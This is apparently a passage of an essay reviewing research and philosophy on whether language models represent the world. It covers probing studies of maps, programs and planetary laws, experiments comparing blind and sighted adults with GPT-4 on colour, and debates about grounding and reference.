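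Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that prediction might be enough in a game. The immediate function of Othello-GPT's states is to help predict the next token, but the most efficient way to do this is to track the board, so tracking it becomes a function too. If this is right, Butlin's doubt has to rest on how much tracking the things that ordinary text is about helps a model predict that text, and not just on the fact that the training objective involves only tokens. The gain is large for a board and small for a kettle in one person's kitchen, and it might be considerable for something like the location of Paris, which affects a great many sentences.

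On this theory, a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything people see, hear and do from birth, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would connect the word "kettle" with the look, sound and weight of kettles, but it would still be predicting records of other people's dealings with the world, just as a language model predicts their writing. They also discuss CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. They argue that its success in training depends on which caption goes with which picture and not on how the world is, so it doesn't represent the world, whereas a text-only model with the right feedback does.

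A body isn't sufficient either, since a language model does not gain new powers of reference just by translating instructions into commands for a robot, as a later summary of *The Vector Grounding Problem* points out. The result is different if training connects perception and action with success. In one experiment, an agent in a virtual room looked at unfamiliar objects and received sentences such as "This is a dax". It then received a reward if it picked up a dax when told to. Coelho Mollo and Millière think there is little doubt that this agent's states came to represent the objects. Some recent robots learn in a similar way from images, language and their own movements.

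Not everyone accepts the theory. Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, maintains that the problem remains unsolved. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the summary, pointed out that engineers also tune the internal states of simple controllers, such as an oven thermostat, so that those states guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that a thermostat represents temperature in a very limited way. They say that a system can have states with content without having a mind or understanding language. If they are right, showing that a model represents kettles would establish less about the model than many people would assume.

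### Maps that a model has to use

A different theory starts from structural resemblance, like that between a map and a city. Rats seem to have a kind of map in their brains. Different brain cells become active in different locations, and cells for neighbouring locations are more strongly connected, so the pattern of connections mirrors the layout of the surroundings. In some models of how rats plan a route, the brain runs through this pattern in advance to find the shortest way.

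Structural correspondence alone is too easy to find, as Newman's objection to Russell showed. The philosopher Nicholas Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), argued that it contributes to content only if the system exploits it. Williams divides this requirement into two questions:

- **Is later processing sensitive to the internal relation?** Neurons may differ slightly in colour, and those differences might happen to match some arrangement outside the head. But nothing in the brain responds to the colour of its neurons, so the match explains nothing.
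- **Does success depend on the match with the outside thing?** Distances between states of a frog's brain might by chance match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. The frog's brain may well use its own states, but the asteroids have nothing to do with whether it catches flies.

Researchers have found maps in language models. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2 and Pythia models the names of tens of thousands of places and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Probes on the largest Llama 2 model reached about 0.91 for places around the world. Probes could also recover dates, such as when historical figures had died, and activity along certain directions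 followed the order of events in time. Abdou and colleagues had earlier reported a more modest correspondence for colours.

The names of nearby places tend to occur in the same texts, so the probes may be picking up patterns of words that happen to resemble a map. Williams thinks it matters which of the two correspondences the model exploits. If it works directly with facts about which names occur together, then the match with the Earth's surface is a by-product, and the model represents only language. This is a serious alternative, but it does not explain why the words are arranged like the places. The arrangements match because people wrote about the places, and a model that exploits the pattern benefits from that even if it does not represent the Earth.

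Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether such maps affect a model's output. As Williams describes the experiment, they trained probes for latitude and longitude on two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They then pushed the activation for a city towards or away from the position that matched its true coordinates. Pushing it away made the models significantly worse at naming the city's country. Pushing it closer helped only slightly, perhaps because the models were already near their best.

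Williams raises two objections. First, the models had only learned to predict text, so their success should be measured by how probable their answers were, not how accurate. This matters less for well-known cities, where the true answer is usually also the one people write. Second, and more importantly, Chen and colleagues did not compare the geographical map with a map of word use. Williams proposes adjusting a model's activations to match one of these structures more closely and the other less closely. If performance improves more when the activations match the real structure, the model exploits that structure. The test needs cases in which the structures differ, such as Australia, where the capital is Canberra but the country's name may occur more often with "Sydney".

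Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) come close to testing sensitivity to an internal relation. They asked models for the capital of Poland after giving Paris as the capital of France. At certain layers, the network added a particular vector to the activation, which changed the likely output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector during other prompts, it also changed "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". Often the intervention made the right capital more probable without changing the answer, and in 37 per cent of cases it had no effect. So the models seem to use a vector that stands for the relation between a country and its capital, though not reliably. The experiment doesn't show whether that relation is between places or between their names.

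*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, later reported such interventions on a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found internal features connected with Texas between the question and the answer, "Austin". When they replaced these with features connected with California, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt did not mention Texas, so the model was combining pieces of information and not just completing a familiar sentence. This is good evidence that the model uses these internal features, and by the standard set out earlier for conveying facts, it shows that the model can draw a conclusion from what it has learned. It does not rule out Williams's alternative, because "Texas" and "Austin" also occur together in text.

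The recent paper *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* used causal analysis in a controlled setting and found that grounding is concentrated in the middle layers of the network. Knowing this helps researchers decide where to intervene, but they would still need a theory of content to decide what the states in those layers are about.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet five conditions on representation: carrying information, affecting behaviour, following familiar patterns of reasoning, matching the structure of what a state represents, and arising from selection. They conclude that the models have robust internal representations, but leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires. Some of their evidence comes from different systems. Their main example of carrying information is Othello-GPT, while their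 examples of matching structure are concepts of colour and direction in language models. The case would be stronger if it showed that one state in one model, trained on ordinary text, meets all five conditions for the same part of the world.

### What a program does

Computer programs are an intermediate case between board games and ordinary language. Bender and Koller argued that a model trained only on Java code could not learn what the programs do. Charles Jin and Martin Rinard tested a related claim in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2024). They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on about a million random programs that move a robot around a small grid. Before each program, the training text gave several examples of the grid's starting and final states, but never the states in between.

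By the end of training, the model wrote correct programs for about 92 per cent of new examples. Jin and Rinard trained a probe to read the robot's intermediate states from the model's activations as it generated each program. The probe became more accurate as the model's training went on. But the activations also contain the program's instructions, so the probe itself might have computed the robot's movements from them.

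To test this, they changed what the instructions meant. For example, an instruction to turn right might now turn the robot left. They kept the model's activations the same and trained new probes to predict the robot's states under the new meanings. If the activations contained only the list of instructions, the new probes should be about as accurate as the original ones. They were significantly less accurate, which suggests that the model had already partly interpreted the programs according to their original meaning.

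The examples before each program resemble the unit tests that Bender and Koller discussed, so the experiment counts against their suggestion that a learner would need special equipment to use such tests. It does not refute their claim about code without any inputs and outputs. The programs describe a robot moving on a grid of symbols, which, like an Othello game, can be written down entirely as text. This makes the robot's world very different from a physical situation such as a person carrying a kettle.

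### Accurate predictions without a coherent map

Millière and Buckner define a world model as a representation that preserves the structure of a domain and on which the system's success depends. They note that a stricter definition could, for instance, also require the representation to be coherent as a whole. Keyon Vafa and colleagues developed a test of coherence in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Some models learned from the shortest routes, others from routes with some random variation, and others from random wandering through the streets.

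The models almost always suggested a legal turn. For the one trained on shortest routes, a probe could identify the current junction more than 90 per cent of the time. By the usual measures, it seemed to have learned the map. Vafa and colleagues then compared different routes that lead to the same junction. If the destination is also the same, any valid way to continue one route is valid for the other, so a model with a coherent map should treat the two alike. The shortest-route model did so only about one time in ten. When they reconstructed the street map implied by a model's directions, it contained streets that do not exist, including some that ran over others at impossible angles.

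Incoherence in a model's map made it worse at finding detours. When Vafa and colleagues closed 1 per cent of the streets, the model's accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to 67 per cent. People's mental maps also contain wrong angles and missing streets, but a driver who knows a city can usually cope with a closed road. The model had less usable information about Manhattan than its success on normal routes suggested, if we judge by whether a system can reach conclusions its text does not state.

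Training data made a large difference. Models trained on random routes were more coherent and handled detours much better, presumably because their data included what happens after a wrong turn. Similarly, the Othello model trained on random games passed the coherence tests, while the one trained on championship games did not. Random games include positions that good players avoid, which helps separate the rules from good players' habits. Most ordinary text is more like the championship games, since people write about what they find useful or interesting and seldom describe every possibility.

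In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and another group of colleagues asked whether a model that predicts the movements of planets has learned the law behind them. They trained a small transformer on simulated solar systems until it could predict the planets' next positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further on a small number of examples of the force acting on a planet. According to Newton, this force is proportional to the two masses multiplied together and divided by the square of the distance between them:

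F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

A model whose predictions relied on this law should have needed few examples to apply it to new planets, but this model's estimates of the force were poor. The formula that best fitted those estimates was complicated and made no physical sense, and it changed when the researchers used a different sample of solar systems. The model had learned to predict orbits, as Kepler could, without learning the law that Newton used to explain them.

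The test shows what a model readily applies to a new task, so it could miss a law that the model represents in a form the extra training did not draw on. But a law that helped with only one task would lack most of the usefulness of Newton's, which covers falling apples and tides as well as planets. Vafa and colleagues also gave a version of the problem to large language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3. The models' training text would have included many explanations of Newton's law, but their estimates did not follow it either. So a model can be able to state the correct law but not apply it to a table of numbers when the prompt doesn't mention gravity. Newer models may be better at recognising an orbit without being told that it is one.

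## Comparisons with human perception, blind adults and vision models

A language model can place "red" near "orange" without having seen either colour. People blind from birth haven't seen these colours either, but they learn the words from the people around them. Comparing blind and sighted people is therefore one way to estimate how much of what people learn by sight can also be learned from language. Blind people can hear, touch and smell, so they aren't text-only learners, but they can't perceive colour through these senses.

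### What blind adults know about animals

John Locke held that no explanation could make a blind person understand light and colour. He suggested that a blind person might learn to call marigolds yellow but suppose that the word described their texture. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared what 20 adults born blind and two groups of sighted adults, one of 20 and one of 35, knew about how animals look. The participants ordered animals by size and height, chose whether each had fur, feathers, scales or skin, and picked the odd one out by shape. They also sorted the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour.

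Thirty animals make 435 pairs. For each pair, the researchers calculated the share of each group that had put both animals in the same pile. They then calculated the rank correlation between the blind group's shares and the sighted group's, which is 1 if both groups put the pairs in the same order, from most to least often grouped together, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The last row of the table measures how easily sighted people described their piles, and is higher when they used few words and agreed on them.

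| | Shape | Skin texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind group with sighted group | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Average sighted individual with sighted group | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Average blind individual with sighted group | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Ease of description | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

Blind people agreed with the sighted least about colour and most about shape, which sighted people described at length and inconsistently. If blind people learned mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have agreed most about colour, the easiest of the three to put into words. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. For example, someone who has learned that robins are birds, and that birds have wings and feathers, can infer that robins have them too without hearing a robin described.

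The mistakes fit this explanation. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur and 30 per cent said that elephants do, as one would expect if they were reasoning that most land mammals are furry. Hardly any said that a bird has fur. Asked for the odd one out among a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe, 65 per cent of sighted participants chose the parrot, presumably because the other two are tall with long necks, while 63 per cent of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inference was sometimes more accurate than sight. More than half of the blind group said correctly that sharks have scales, while most of the sighted group said that they have skin. The scales are too fine to see easily.

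Two other explanations for the colour result remain. One is Locke's, that blind people know shape by touch and so can use a description of a shape, whereas "white" connects with nothing they have experienced. Kim and colleagues could not rule this out, though they point out that blind people learn a good deal about colour. The other is that people seldom mention colour, even though it is easy to describe. Few parents, for example, tell a child that a polar bear is white when both can see it. Kim and colleagues knew of no evidence for this explanation, but Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, argued in reply that what sighted people say is little help in learning the typical colours of animals. If they are right, the result reflects what sighted people leave unsaid more than how blind people learn.

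Either way, blind and sighted people agreed more about broad groups than about individual animals. Both ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows, but only the sighted consistently ranked bears above cows. Later work found the same unevenness. In *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, the two groups disagreed more about how similar a crow is to a dove than about how similar a swamp is to a bay. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* found that blind people gestured as often as sighted people for things they could handle, such as a banana, but less often for animals. Blind people could still use what they had learned from handling an object when they were given only its name.

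### What blind adults know about colour

Knowing what colour a thing is differs from understanding why things have the colours they do. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) tested both in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) reports that they asked 20 blind and 19 sighted people about 54 objects. Only half of the blind participants gave yellow as a common colour for bananas, while almost all of the sighted participants did. But both groups thought that two strawberries or two stop signs would probably be the same colour, and that two books were less likely to be.

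The researchers then described an imaginary island with objects that nobody had ever seen, such as green gems used for power and yellow devices that spray chemicals in the home. Participants judged how likely the next object of each kind was to be the same colour. Both groups again expected natural objects to have a consistent colour, and artificial objects too if the colour served a purpose. When asked why objects such as stop signs have their colours, about half of each group mentioned convention and about a quarter mentioned visibility.

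Marina Bedny, the senior researcher, thinks Locke had things backwards. "Talking to people conveys in-depth understanding of color better than arbitrary color facts," she said in the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021). The experiments support her view of how colour works in people's lives. Locke's defenders could reply that someone can work out that all stop signs share a colour, and why they should, without knowing what any colour looks like. The experiments do not test whether blind people know what colours look like, and it is hard to see how a question with a verbal answer could.

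Knowing a colour fact may also differ from using it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that most blind participants in an earlier study by Connolly and colleagues could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them into groups. Sighted people tend to judge red heavier than yellow, and *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age do too, but to a lesser extent. Nobody could have learned this from the weight of red things, so the blind participants likely learned it from language. The weaker effect suggests that seeing the colours strengthens the association.

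### A language model given the same questions

*Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, by Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, compares 19 blind people, two groups of sighted people (of 19 and 40) and a version of GPT-4 that accepted only text. The researchers asked them all how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. The objects came in 30 pairs of similar shape. In each pair, having many colours would help one object do its job but not the other. For example, the researchers paired a fairy-tale book with an instruction manual, and fruit sweets with painkillers.

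All of them gave more colours to the fairy-tale book and objects like it. A separate group of sighted people had rated how much many colours would help each object do its job. These ratings predicted the blind group's answers (a correlation of 0.82) about as well as the sighted group's (0.84). The blind participants also gave such reasons, for example that fairy-tale books are for children and colours catch a child's attention. Sighted participants more often mentioned books they owned.

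The first column of the next table shows how well individual answers across all 60 objects matched those of the comparison group or model. The second shows how well the groups agreed about the differences within pairs, such as how many more colours a fairy-tale book has than a manual.

| Comparison | All objects | Differences within pairs |
|---|---|---|
| sighted with other sighted people | 0.72 | 0.86 |
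| blind with sighted | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| blind with GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| sighted with GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

GPT-4 matched blind and sighted people equally well in the first column. In the second, it matched the blind group (a correlation of 0.60) but not reliably the sighted group, whose correlation of 0.23 over 30 pairs could easily be chance. The gap between the two correlations could also be partly chance, so it does not establish that GPT-4 and blind people share a way of thinking about colour that they both learned from words. Hauptman and colleagues conclude more cautiously that GPT-4 and blind people learn from language in partly different ways, and they leave open whether GPT-4 has anything like a theory of why objects are colourful.

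GPT-4's own explanations don't help settle this. It justified its answer about manuals with the words "Most I've seen", which a sighted person might write but which cannot accurately describe how GPT-4 reached its answer. It is also unclear whether GPT-4 learned only from text. Hauptman and colleagues describe this version as trained only on text, but OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in 2023 as a model that could also take images. A version that accepts only text may still have learned from pictures, so its score is weaker evidence of what can be learned from text alone than the score of a model whose training data are public.

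Large models are better than blind people at naming an object's colour when that colour is arbitrary. GPT-4 answers "brown" for aardvarks and "pink" for axolotls, while half of the blind participants in Bedny's studies did not call bananas yellow. The obvious explanation is that the models have been trained on far more language than a person encounters. By the age of 20, a person has taken in between 30 million and 400 million words, which Xie and Alanwar put at three to five orders of magnitude less than a large language model's training text. Some smaller models answer "green" for bananas, because people mention a banana's colour more often when it is unusual. Blind people don't seem to be misled by this, which is some reason to think that they aren't simply counting words.

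### The arrangement of colours in a model

Questions about particular objects test a learner's knowledge of colour one fact at a time, but researchers have also compared whole arrangements of colours. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou et al., 2021) compared language models' vectors for colour words with CIELAB, a system of coordinates in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. The two arrangements corresponded significantly, and the match was better on average for warm colours than for cool ones.

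Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, calls this kind of match second-order similarity. The claim is that the vector for "red" is related to the vectors for other colour words as red is related to the other colours, even though the vector itself has nothing in common with red things.

Marjieh and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison beyond colour in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*. They asked GPT models to rate how similar pairs of stimuli were, and the ratings correlated significantly with people's in all six "modalities": pitch, loudness, colours, consonants, taste and timbre. Four of these concern hearing, and none concerns touch or smell. From the models' ratings alone, the researchers could recover the colour wheel, on which hues run in a circle from red through yellow, green and blue back to red. They treated GPT-4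 as trained on images as well as text, but found that this brought no particular improvement for vision.

Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Nature Human Behaviour*, used a much broader range of words and reached a less favourable result. They compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with those of several large models. The models matched people best on ratings that had little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant a thing is. They did less well on how far people experience a thing by sight, smell or touch, and worst on how far people experience it through actions of the hand, foot or mouth. Models trained on images were closer to people specifically on features related to vision.

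The two results about images may be compatible. People have written so much about the relations between colours that pictures may have added little for the colours Marjieh and colleagues used. For thousands of ordinary words, pictures may supply information that text lacks. Because the improvement in the second study was specific to vision, it is stronger evidence that images helped than a general improvement would be. A model trained on images usually also differs in size and data from one trained without them. Those differences could make it better at everything, but they would not obviously help more with vision.

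### Facts about colour that people have written down

A model could know that red resembles orange because people use the words in similar ways, or because someone wrote that orange lies between red and yellow. Colour is especially open to this confound, since designers and programmers write colours as numbers. In the code for web pages, each named colour has a value made up of amounts of red, green and blue, from 0 to 255:

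| Name | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| tomato | 255 | 99 | 71 |
| orange | 255 | 165 | 0 |
| navy | 0 | 0 | 128 |

The distance between two rows is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. For tomato and orange it is √(0² + 66² + 71²), or about 97. For tomato and navy it is √(255² + 99² + 57²), or about 279. Anyone, including Mary in her black-and-white room, could therefore work out from text that tomato is more like orange than like navy. These distances match perceived differences only roughly, but there are also published formulas for converting the values to CIELAB, where distances match perceived differences more closely.

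Text does contain the arrangement of colours, since a table of colour values is text. But many people find the colour results striking because the arrangement seems to have emerged from ordinary talk about blood, lemons and the sky. To establish that it did, researchers would have to train a new model on text without the tables and the explicit comparisons, or use properties that people rarely write down. The questions about fairy-tale books and manuals come closer to the second approach, because few people have recorded how many colours a manual has. Hauptman and colleagues still could not tell whether GPT-4 inferred its answers or generalised from descriptions of similar objects.

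### Matching colours without labels

To correlate two arrangements, we need to know which word goes with which colour. Kawakita and colleagues (2024) compared arrangements without assuming this pairing. To see how this is possible, suppose that people have rated how different four colours look, from 0 to 10, and that we have the distances between four words in a model but have hidden which word is which. The table for this invented example shows the correct pairing so that we can check the method.

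| Pair | Difference seen by people | Distance in the model |
|---|---|---|
| red, orange | 2 | 3 |
| red, yellow | 5 | 5 |
| red, blue | 9 | 9 |
| orange, yellow | 3 | 3 |
| orange, blue | 8 | 7 |
| yellow, blue | 7 | 7 |

There are 24 ways to assign four words to four colours. For each one, we add up the mismatches between the two columns. The correct assignment gives a total of 2. Exchanging "red" and "yellow" gives 6, and every other assignment gives at least 6. So if we have both sets of distances, we can work out which word means red without being told.

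Kawakita and colleagues applied a more efficient version of this idea to 93 colours, which have too many possible assignments to try them all. GPT-4's arrangement could be matched remarkably well to that of people with typical colour vision, and GPT-3.5's less well. Matching without labels is a more demanding test than a correlation because it exposes mistakes that a correlation can miss. Two arrangements may correlate because both separate the reds from the blues, even if the individual reds are in the wrong order.

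The method works only if the arrangement is lopsided enough. If hues formed a perfectly even circle, we could rotate or flip it without changing any distances, and "red" would fit green as well as it fits red. Human colour space is less regular. People can distinguish more shades in some regions than in others, and the most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue.

A successful match therefore limits the problem that the permutation argument raised, since the distances rule out nearly all the ways of shuffling the colour words. But the second set of distances came from people who looked at colours. The researchers had both sets and did the matching, whereas the model had only its own. The reader in the Thai library would get similar outside help from a book whose plot she already knew.

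A match also leaves out how red looks. The six human ratings in the table are just numbers, and a person born blind could use them to solve the puzzle. She would then know which word goes with the colour that sighted people see on tomatoes, and could predict their judgments about shades she had never discussed with them. But if acquaintance is direct awareness of a quality, solving the puzzle would not acquaint her with red. Someone who thinks a colour experience is nothing more than its place among other experiences would disagree, because on that view the arrangement contains everything there is to know. That is a philosophical claim about experience, and a better match would not be evidence for it.

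### Text models and vision models

Huh and colleagues (2024) compared language models with vision models, which learn from pictures. They propose that both kinds of model converge on the same representation of reality as they become larger and better. They named this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of real things. According to the hypothesis, a caption and a photograph are like two shadows of the same scene, and models that learn to account for either one well enough end up with similar representations of that scene.

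One way to measure convergence uses pictures with captions. For each picture, we list the pictures to which a vision model gives the most similar vectors, and then the pictures whose captions a language model places closest to the original picture's caption. The score is the share of pictures that the two lists have in common. Huh and colleagues found that better language models matched vision models more closely, but the highest score was about 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect match. With lists of ten, that is fewer than two pictures in common. Lists chosen at random from a thousand pictures would share only about 1% of their pictures, so the overlap is far from accidental. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 is a strong match obscured by noise or a weak match.

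The hypothesis is about where the trend leads, but a rising score does not show that the score will eventually reach 1. A caption such as "a kettle on a stove" omits the angle of the spout and the light on the lid, and a vision model may need both. Text also includes promises and arguments, which have no visual appearance. If the two kinds of data contain different information, the models should converge only on the information that both contain.

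In *Harnessing the universal geometry of embeddings*, Jha and colleagues (2025) used the similarity between text models to translate one model's vectors into another's. They trained the translation system without any examples of matching vectors. The translated vectors were close to those the second model would have produced for the same text, even when the two models had different architectures and training data. This is strong evidence that the models' vectors are arranged in similar ways. But both models learned from text, so the similarity could come from how people write, regardless of how writing relates to the world.

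### How far to trust a similarity score

Scores such as these can make two systems look more alike than they are, depending on the method used. A common method fits a linear map, which predicts each coordinate in one space as a weighted sum of the coordinates in another. If a model's vectors have 1,000 numbers and the test has 50 colour words, the map has 1,000 adjustable weights for each coordinate and only 50 values to reproduce. It can normally fit them perfectly, even if the vectors are random. The fit is evidence of similarity only if the map also works for words that were not used to fit it. Some other measures have a similar bias, so a larger model with longer vectors may get a higher score without having learned more.

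It is sensible to compare the score with what the same method gives on shuffled data. Kim and colleagues did this when they compared blind and sighted people. They shuffled the animals in one group's table 1,000 times and counted how often a shuffled table matched as well as the real one. Even their weakest correlation, 0.35 for colour, passed this test easily. But passing shows only that two arrangements have something in common. The correlation for shape, 0.81, also passed, although the blind group put gorillas and bears in with deer and the sighted group kept them apart.

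Averages also hide differences between people, who do not all share a single arrangement. Xie and Alanwar cite a study of common nouns which found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of words such as "penguin" among 100 people, most of whom assumed that everyone else shared their own. A model may therefore match the average without matching any individual, or differ from the average by no more than many people do. A model's score is best compared with how well one person matches the rest. Among sighted people, that figure was 0.53 for the animals' colours and 0.74 for their texture, so a model scoring 0.5 would be close to human agreement on colour but well below it on texture.

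### Søgaard's argument from matching

Piantadosi and Hill argued that models can learn the roles of words from text, with reference as an optional extra. Søgaard, one of the researchers in the 2021 colour study, thinks such results answer the philosophical question of whether models know only how pieces of text relate to each other or also how text relates to the world. He calls the first kind of knowledge inferential semantics and the second referential semantics, and argues that models have both.

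His main evidence is translation. Suppose that we have one model trained only on English and another trained only on Spanish. Earlier researchers could line up the two sets of word vectors if they had a few dozen known pairs, such as the numerals or words that one language had borrowed from the other. Later, they managed it without any pairs by training two networks against each other:

1. The first network moves the English vectors into the Spanish space.
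2. The second network receives a mixture of moved vectors and real Spanish ones, and learns to tell them apart.
3. The first network adjusts its mapping to make the second network fail.
4. The two repeat this until the second can no longer tell the difference.

The mapping is typically simple, like a rotation, and moves the whole space together, so it cannot place words one at a time. If the two spaces have similar shapes, "dog" should land near "perro", and we can build a dictionary from such pairs. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only syntax or inferential semantics, and that since it is possible, they must have learned something more.

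The first premise is doubtful. "Dog" and "perro" have nearly the same conceptual role, because English and Spanish speakers draw nearly the same conclusions from them. If each model learned only these roles, their arrangements would still have similar shapes and we could still match them. Someone who believes in inferential semantics alone should therefore expect the translation to succeed. The best explanation for the similarity of the roles is probably that both communities live among dogs. This explanation connects the text to the world through its writers, and nobody who accepts inferential semantics needs to deny that connection.

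Matches with other kinds of data support Søgaard better, since pictures and brain scans are not text. He cites experiments that mapped language models onto vision models, databases of facts and recordings of brain activity. But in the experiment with vision models that he describes most fully, the alignment needed "very little supervision", so it still needed some known pairs. He also concedes that poor measures of success have compromised some of the work on brain scans.

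Newman objects that structure alone tells us almost nothing. Søgaard replies that a match between models is not trivial, because we fix the measure of distance, the cosine, before we look for a match. This is a good reply, since in the example with four colours, someone free to choose any relation could defend all 24 assignments, but with the distances fixed, only one fits best. Søgaard's reply resembles Lewis's answer to Putnam, except that a mathematical measure takes the place of natural properties. But someone still has to decide that cosines in a model should correspond to differences between colours, and that decision isn't part of the model.

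Søgaard thinks that language models also meet Shea's requirement that a system use the correspondence and owe its success to it. The models draw analogies by adding and subtracting vectors, and several studies found that models perform better when their vectors are arranged more like those for other languages or more like databases of facts. However, this is a correlation, and training a model on more text would probably improve both the match and the performance. A better test would be Williams's proposal to change how a model's vectors are arranged and see which match affects performance.

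Søgaard distinguishes strong reference, to the world as it is in itself, from weak reference, to the world as people or other systems represent it, and claims that there is evidence only for the weak kind. He considers this a small concession because he thinks people rarely have direct access to the world either. The concession is larger for a text-only model than for a person, because sight connects a person's representation of a kettle to kettles, while the model depends on someone else to do the matching.

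He also denies that history alone is enough. Two models trained on the same text from different random starting points might both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", though one associates "door" with slamming and the other associates it with Benny. Their words have the same history, yet the first model seems to understand the sentence better. The example shows that understanding depends on what is inside a model, but not that reference does. An externalist would say that "door" refers to doors in both cases, just as Luke's "Peano" referred to Peano. Søgaard's conclusion is compatible with this, because he thinks that the reference of colour words is more naturally fixed by an internal arrangement, and that of proper names by a chain of speakers.

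### What words leave out, and what a camera adds

Xie and Alanwar approach the question through communication theory. People speak at about 39 bits per second, a rate that is similar across 17 languages, while their senses take in roughly a billion. Most of that input is repetitive, so the ratio exaggerates how much a description loses, but it shows why speakers have to be selective. Saying "car" works because the listener already knows what cars look like. Xie and Alanwar compare communicating in words to a parlour game in which one person describes a picture and another draws it. The drawing is never the same as the original, but a third person can usually tell what it shows.

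A camera can supply some of what the words omit, as long as the system uses it. Xie and Alanwar tested this by giving models conflicting information in pictures and in text. The ideal way to combine two estimates is to weight each by its reliability, which is one divided by the square of its typical error. Suppose that a picture suggests a kettle is at 80 degrees, with a typical error of 2, and a note suggests 90, with an error of 4. The reliabilities are 1/4 and 1/16, so the picture gets four-fifths of the weight:

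0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 90 = 82

If blurring raised the picture's error to 4 as well, the best estimate would move to 85. The six models tested, which all take both images and text, shifted their estimates in the right direction, but only between 11 and 82 per cent as steeply as the ideal. Many of their answers just copied the text.

The results for robots were starker. One control system completed the instructed task in 97 per cent of trials when only the instruction identified the task. In scenes whose layout also identified the task, it ignored a changed instruction every time. In a separate test, every frame of the training data contained a visual tag that identified the task, but the system never learned to use it because the instructions were already sufficient. Training rewards a system for using whatever is sufficient. This may be another reason why training on images sometimes adds so little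 to what a model can do with colours, since the text was already enough for most of the questions.

Xie and Alanwar conclude that a model should use language to communicate with people, but not to represent things internally. They rely partly on evidence from people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language but can still do arithmetic and reason about what others think. This shows that such thinking can continue without language, but these people had used language for years before they lost it, and may have needed it to learn to think this way. Vision systems provide more direct evidence, because those trained without any language now represent images as well as those trained with captions. A vision system can learn what a kettle looks like from pictures alone, just as a language model can learn from text alone that people boil water in one.

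## How deployed systems behave, and what researchers conclude

Most people form their opinion of language models by using them. A chatbot seems to understand rhyme if it explains a rhyme scheme correctly, and to understand very little if it gets a simple riddle wrong. Both judgments infer what a system is able to do (its competence) from what it did on one occasion (its performance). Millière and Buckner point out that a system can succeed at a task without the relevant competence, or fail despite having it.

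In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up every remark in a database of all possible exchanges. It would perform perfectly without working anything out. Language models differ from this machine because they produce text that is absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. But a model may have seen a test question, or one very like it, during training. It may also rely on a shortcut, such as a word that occurs mostly in questions whose answer is "yes". In either case, a high score is little evidence of how the model would do on other questions.

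A low score can also mislead. People tend to accept the invalid argument "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" because its conclusion is true. Language models show the same bias. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that a model can contain a general procedure for such arguments and still answer wrongly, because facts stored elsewhere in the network override the procedure. Good tests therefore use new questions, ideally in pairs that differ only in the feature of interest.

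### Correct definitions and wrong examples

A teacher can usually tell whether a student has understood a concept by asking a few questions about it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that this works because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question about the middle line exposes the mistake.

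They define this idea formally. Let X be all the strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation f gives each string the value 1 if it counts as valid and 0 if it does not, and f* is the correct interpretation. F is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a smallest set of strings S for which the following holds:

if f is in F, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

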